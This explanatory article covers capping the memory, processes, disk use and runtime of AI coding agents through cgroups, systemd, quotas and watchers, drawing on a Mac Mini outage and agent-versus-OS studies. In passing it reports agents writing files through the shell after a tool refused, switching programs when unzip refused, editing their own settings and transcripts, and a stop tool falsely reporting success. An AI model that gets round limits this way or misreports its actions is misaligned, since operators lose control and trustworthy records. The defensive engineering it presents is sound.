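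Suppose the agent marks a test run as light, but it needs 1.2 GB. The test slows down at 256 MB, and a monitoring program raises the test's threshold to 1 GB and then to 4 GB. The wrong hint only delays the test. If the command is instead a runaway search, it keeps growing until the tool calls together reach 4.5 GB and the kernel kills one of their processes. The harness still has half a gigabyte and keeps the conversation. If an agent marks every command as heavy, its tool calls are still limited to 4.5 GB in total.

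The ceiling only works if the agent can't change it, so the agent's user account must not have write access to the operator's settings. Ceilings also don't stop a hundred agents from exhausting the machine together, since their ceilings add up to 500 GB. The operator still has to delay some of the heavy commands, as TideSand does, and an honest hint would help the operator choose which ones.

A developer running one agent on a laptop hardly faces this dilemma, because there are no other agents to make room for. On a machine with 16 GB, a hard limit of 8 GB would be about twice the highest peak that Zheng and colleagues recorded, and it would still stop a 20 GB search before it exhausted the machine's memory. Setting `memory.max` reserves no memory, so other programs can use whatever the agent does not.

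## Limits that still hold when the agent misbehaves

The kernel enforces a memory cap whatever state the agent is in. Many other checks are part of the software they are supposed to restrain, and can fail along with it. Trailor's *The thirteen-hour outage and the doorman* describes how such a failure crashed a Mac Mini that ran a personal assistant built on Claude.

### Checks that failed with the system

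Trailor, a developer, had set up a health check that ran every ten minutes. A failed check raised an alert, which launched a Claude agent to investigate. Each of the agent's tool calls triggered hooks, two of which started further Claude processes, for example to review a command. Those processes normally finished within seconds.

One Friday night, a warning kept switching on and off. The software was supposed to ignore repeated alerts, but the set of failed checks differed slightly each time, so it treated each alert as new. The agent investigating the alert timed out on the busy machine and left about fifty orphaned processes, which made the machine busier. This happened ten times in thirteen hours. At the peak, more than 1,400 processes were running and 15 of the machine's 16 GB of memory were in use. The watchdog, which has to run regularly to show that the machine is still working, could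 not get enough processor time, and the kernel crashed.

Ten launches with fifty leftovers each account for only about 500 of the 1,400 processes. The hooks and other helpers presumably started the rest.

The assistant already had three protections. Its server checked the load on the machine, the investigating agent had a timeout, and the hooks limited how many copies could run at once. Trailor concluded that they failed because they were part of the system that had broken down. The timeout made things worse because it ended the investigation but not the processes the investigation had started.

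### The outside watcher and what it would miss

Trailor then built a watcher, a separate program that counts the user's processes every five seconds. If there are more than 1,000, it creates a kill-switch file and signals Claude's background processes to terminate. It kills any that are still running 30 seconds later. Every hook checks for the file first, so the hooks stay off even if the watcher stops running. The file is kept outside `/tmp` because a restart would delete it there and let the assistant start again right after a crash.

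Other caps restrict how work starts and how long it runs. Alerts can launch at most two investigations an hour and five a day. Programs that start Claude must go through a shared gate, which runs up to five tasks at once and lets twenty more wait. The gate checks the machine's condition when a task joins the queue and again when a slot opens. A task still running after 28 minutes is sent a request to end, and after 30 minutes it is forcibly killed.

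The daily cap would have halved the ten launches that night, and it does not depend on recognising that two alerts have the same cause. The watcher has more gaps:

- **Speed.** Trailor estimates that the count could overshoot by about 250 between checks, which assumes 50 new processes a second. A loop that doubled every second would go from 1,000 processes to the Mac's limit of 2,666 in under two seconds.
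- **Other processes.** The watcher stops certain kinds of Claude process. Test workers or servers that they leave behind could survive.
- **Other resources.** One process with a memory leak or an endless log would not raise the count. The gate checks memory only before a task starts.
- **Shared authority.** The watcher appears to run under the same account as the agents, so an agent tidying up unfamiliar files and processes could delete the switch or stop the watcher.

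Trailor published this account two hours after turning on the gate. It is good evidence of how the old checks failed, but it can't show how well the new ones work.

### Three tests for a protection

Li and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems in October 2026 and found the same weakness across the agents. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for each one's counterpart in agents. Eleven worked much as they do in an operating system, 40 existed in a weaker or different form, and 65 were missing.

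All six mechanisms for resource accounting were missing: limits on single processes, limits on groups of processes, disk quotas, network limits, records of which task used what, and token budgets.

These verdicts cover only the agent's own software, and the computer it runs on may well have such limits available. The researchers tested 25 mechanisms and changed two verdicts from missing to weakly protected as a result. They based another 84 verdicts on reading documentation and designs, and tested none of the six for resource accounting. The verdict on token budgets already looks too strong for Codex, since test versions of it have a budget shared by all the agents on a task.

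To judge whether a protection is reliable, Li and colleagues use three tests from a 1972 computer security study by James P. Anderson:

1. Nothing can bypass it.
2. The program it governs cannot alter it.
3. It is small and simple enough for someone to check that it works.

A rule in the prompt, such as "never start more than ten processes", fails all three. The model may not follow it. Other text in the same prompt can override it, and it may disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Nobody can check in advance how the model will respond to it.

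Moving the check out of the prompt is not always enough. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, but in all five of the researchers' runs the model wrote the file through the shell instead. In four of those runs, it did so after the tool had refused. Some agents also switched to another program when `unzip` refused a large archive. With approvals turned off, all three agents that Li and colleagues tested could edit their own settings files, so a limit stored there would fail the second test.

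A process cap in the kernel can hold even when the agent misbehaves, because the kernel checks every new process and an ordinary user account cannot change an administrator's setting. A developer can test the cap by deliberately reaching it.

### Capping the number of processes

On Linux, `pids.max` caps the number of processes in a cgroup. At the cap, the kernel refuses to start another process and returns an error. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a memory limit is no substitute, because a fork bomb is likely to use up the available process IDs before it reaches the memory limit.

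The count includes threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, so a numerical program with 16 threads counts as 16. New processes join their parent's group, so the cap covers the whole process tree, including orphans.

A command can get around the cap by using a program outside the capped group, such as Docker or a job scheduler, to start a new process. That process then belongs to the other program's group, so an agent under a cap should not have free access to such programs.

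The older per-user limit counts every process with the same user ID, according to GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage*. On a developer's own account, that includes the browser and the editor, so a cap of 512 could stop an agent from starting its first command.

Each process has its own copy of the per-user limit and passes it to its children, so the developer with the faulty `pgrep` could restrict Claude Code without restricting other programs.

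On Linux, the per-user limit also counts threads and does not apply to processes with certain administrator privileges, according to CS50's *getrlimit, setrlimit, prlimit*, a copy of the Linux manual. It may therefore not restrain an agent that runs as administrator. It works best when the agent has its own ordinary user account.

### Capping disk space

Cgroups can slow disk writes through `io.max`, which limits bytes per second, but they cannot cap the space those writes use. Slowing a runaway log from 200 to 20 megabytes a second would stretch the time it takes to fill 100 GB from about eight minutes to 83. That gives someone more time to notice, but the limit also slows legitimate builds.

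A disk quota limits the total space that a user or a folder can take up, and the file system enforces it. A fixed-size volume has a similar effect. The developer gives the agent a separate file system of, say, 40 GB. When it is full, writes inside it fail and the rest of the disk is unaffected. The developer should reserve the full 40 GB at the start, because a volume that grows as needed can still run out of space if the underlying disk fills up.

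Both methods need a sandbox or strict file permissions to stop the agent from writing elsewhere, including to shared temporary folders, which are easy to overlook.

Linux can also limit the size of any file that a process writes. According to a copy of the Linux manual at repo.or.cz, exceeding this limit ends the process by default. The limit stops a single endless log early, but it doesn't stop a process from writing thousands of smaller files.

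### Ending the whole group

A time limit should apply to every process the agent has started. Trailor's first timeout and the one in the GitNexus hook each ended only one process and left others running.

Killing processes one at a time from a list is unreliable during a runaway, because new ones can start after the list is made. On Linux, writing 1 to a control group's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in the group and its subgroups, including any that start while the kill is under way. The normal sequence is still to ask programs to stop, wait briefly, and then kill whatever remains.

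During an incident, a developer can write 1 to `cgroup.freeze` to pause the group and see what is running before ending it, although paused processes keep their memory. The `cgroup.events` file shows whether any live process remains in the group.

### A configuration for one agent

Suppose a developer wants to leave one agent running unattended on a Linux laptop with 32 GB of memory and 16 processor cores. The developer can set most of the limits through systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems.

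| Setting | Reason for the number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `MemoryHigh=10G`, `MemoryMax=12G` | Up to three times the highest measured peak of about 4 GB; leaves 20 GB for other programs | Very large builds slow down or fail |
| `MemorySwapMax=0` | Keeps a runaway from filling swap and slowing the laptop | Idle data cannot move to disk |
| `TasksMax=512` | 16 test workers with 16 threads each need 256; this allows twice that | Heavily parallel jobs fail |
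| `CPUQuota=1200%` | Leaves four of the 16 cores for other work | Jobs that use all cores take about a third longer |
| 40 GB volume | More than twice the largest task image measured, 17.3 GB | The space is reserved even when empty |
| `LimitFSIZE=10G` | Stops one file from taking more than a quarter of the volume | Very large datasets need an exception |
| `RuntimeMaxSec=2h`, `TimeoutStopSec=30s` | About 15 times the median task of eight minutes, then half a minute to shut down | Long jobs need an exception |

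Zheng and colleagues measured the memory peak, image size and task time. The other values are reasonable starting points. After a week of normal use, the developer can check `pids.peak`, which records the most processes a group has had at once, and set the process cap to about twice that number.

The agent runs under its own user account, without administrator rights or access to Docker. It works on a separate copy of the project on its volume, and a sandbox prevents it from writing anywhere else. Its temporary files and the harness's saved conversations are also kept on that volume.

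Systemd gives each user a slice, which is a cgroup for everything in that user's sessions. The developer puts the memory, process and processor limits in an administrator's settings file for the agent account's slice, and assigns the service that runs the harness to the same slice. The limits then also cover a second session. The developer sets the file-size and time limits on the service itself.

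If the kernel kills any process in a service for using too much memory, systemd stops the whole service by default. The service should set `OOMPolicy=continue` so that the agent can survive the loss of a test run and respond to the error. The kernel could still kill the harness, so commands should run in a separate group if the harness allows it.

The separate account is probably the inconvenience a developer will notice most. Its files belong to a different user, it needs its own login for the code repository, and someone has to move finished work back to the main copy. Running the agent under the developer's own account is easier, but it makes the limits easier to escape.

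### Replaying two failures

The first test is a script that starts another copy of itself and waits, as in The AI Scientist. If each copy uses 200 MB and starts the next after ten seconds, the group reaches 10 GB after about eight minutes, with 50 copies, and the kernel starts to slow it down. If the group still grows to 12 GB, the kernel kills one of its processes. The developer's own programs still have 20 GB.

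If each copy also runs 16 threads, the process cap takes effect first, at about 32 copies. Both caps are necessary. A script that uses 10 MB per copy, with each copy starting two more, would reach the process cap after eight generations while using only about 5 GB, so the memory limit would not have stopped it.

Neither cap ends the runaway. After the system kills a process or refuses to start one, the remaining copies may keep trying to start more. The harness is in the same group, so it may also be unable to start a cleanup command. The developer can open a terminal on the main account and stop the service. If nobody is there, the time limit ends it after at most two hours. Separate process caps for the harness and its commands would leave the agent room to fix the problem itself.

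The second test is an endless log that grows by 200 MB a second. It reaches the 10 GB file limit in 50 seconds, and the operating system then sends a signal that would end many programs. Python ignores this signal, so a Python program gets an error instead and may keep running, but it cannot make the file any larger.

If the program starts a new log file every gigabyte, it never reaches the file size limit. With 25 GB free, the volume fills in about two minutes. The agent's work then fails, and the harness may be unable to save its conversation. The developer can still save files elsewhere on the laptop, which is why the agent needs its own copy of the project. The developer has to delete the logs afterward.

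None of these limits covers model calls. The agent still needs its own API key with a hard spending limit, and a token budget if the harness offers one.

### macOS and Windows

macOS has no cgroups, so it has no equivalent way to cap the total memory of a process tree or kill the whole tree at once. Trailor wanted to lower the system's per-user limit from 2,666 processes to 1,000, but a built-in protection blocked the change even for an administrator. Turning that protection off would have weakened the Mac's security in other ways, so Trailor used the watcher. A lower limit set in the shell before the agent starts is still possible, as the case of the faulty `pgrep` shows. A developer can also give the agent a volume with a size quota.

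A Windows job object can limit the number of processes in a group and their total memory, and can end them all together. The program that starts the agent normally has to create the job object, and Windows has no everyday command for this comparable to the systemd settings. Windows can also set disk quotas per user, but its standard desktop versions can't set them per folder.

On both systems, the simplest way to get the full set of limits is to run the agent in a Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The developer sets its memory, its number of processor cores and the maximum size of its virtual disk. A fork bomb inside can make the virtual machine unusable, but it can't use up the host's process numbers, and shutting the machine down ends everything in it. The virtual machine needs memory and disk space for a second operating system, and access to shared files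 is often slower.

### Whether a container is enough

A container solves part of the problem. Stopping it ends every process inside, and deleting it removes temporary files and installed packages. A disposable container is probably a more reliable way to remove leftovers than asking an agent to clean up.

By default, Docker doesn't limit a container's memory or number of processes. If the developer gives the container access to a project folder on the host, a log that keeps growing in that folder will fill the host's disk and remain after the container is gone. An agent with access to Docker's control socket can also start new containers outside its own.

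A container meets these objections only if it has caps on memory, processes and disk space. Docker can cap memory with `--memory` and processes with `--pids-limit`. Its disk limit works only with some storage setups, so a fixed-size volume is often easier. Li and colleagues note that isolating the agent as a whole adds no protection inside it. One sub-agent can still take all the memory that the others need.

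Disposable containers also take up disk space and are slow to start. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, images ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB, and the images for 111 tasks took up 456 GB. Reusing a container avoids the delay but lets leftovers accumulate again. One container per task is a sensible compromise for unattended work, but a developer at the keyboard may prefer to keep one for the day.

### Retries, triggers, logs and stops

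Limits contain a failure after it starts. Some simple practices make failures less likely and easier to recover from.

**Retries need a limit and growing delays.** Li and colleagues found that agents leave retries to the model, with no enforced delay between attempts. An overloaded service then gets more requests just when it can handle fewer. A harness could wait 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes between attempts, which gives six attempts in 31 minutes. Retrying every 30 seconds would give more than sixty in the same time. Small random changes to the delays prevent several agents from retrying at the same moment.

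After the last attempt, the harness should stop and report the error. Before repeating a command, it should check whether an earlier attempt partly succeeded, because a repeat might start a second server or send a message twice. Growing delays between attempts may leave the agent idle for several minutes after the service has recovered.

**An automatic start must not be able to trigger itself.** The session hook that launched two more sessions was an obvious loop. Trailor's loop was harder to see because machine load was one of its steps. A developer can look for such loops by listing everything that starts an agent and everything an agent session causes.

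In Trailor's redesign, the phone notification also no longer depends on whether an agent starts, so a person can still get the alert after the limit on investigations is reached. If the same set of failed checks returns within 24 hours, the software updates the existing investigation instead of starting a new one. This rule would not have caught the alerts on the night of the crash, because the set of failed checks kept changing, so the cap on launches is still needed. However, the cap means that no agent will investigate the sixth alert of the day, even if it is a serious new problem.

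**Logs should be outside the agent's reach.** In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts when approvals were off. An agent could also destroy a log by accident, for example with a cleanup script that deletes the record of the failure it was cleaning up. A runaway process that fills the disk could stop the log when it is most needed.

A separate account should write the log to a different volume, with its own size limit. The log should include process counts and memory use as well as the conversation, because the conversation may never show a script's child processes. The kernel's `pids.events` file records how often a group has hit its process cap. Keeping these logs takes some disk space and requires protecting any passwords that commands print.

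**Someone should test the stop mechanism before it is needed.** Claude Code's stop tool reported success while the process kept running, so a success message doesn't prove the process has stopped. The first version of Trailor's watcher left a file open each time it launched a program, and after some hours it would have stopped launching anything while still looking healthy. Other AI models reviewed it and found the fault before it caused harm.

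On the 32 GB laptop, a safe test is a script that starts 600 processes that only sleep, run from the agent's account:

1. The kernel should refuse new processes at about 512.
2. The developer should still be able to open a terminal and save a file.
3. Stopping the service should leave no live processes in its group.
4. The agent should start again normally, with its last conversation intact.

Trailor's checklist includes a similar test of recovery after a cap takes effect. The test takes a few minutes and interrupts any work the agent is doing. The developer should repeat it after updates to the harness, since an update can change how the harness starts and stops commands.
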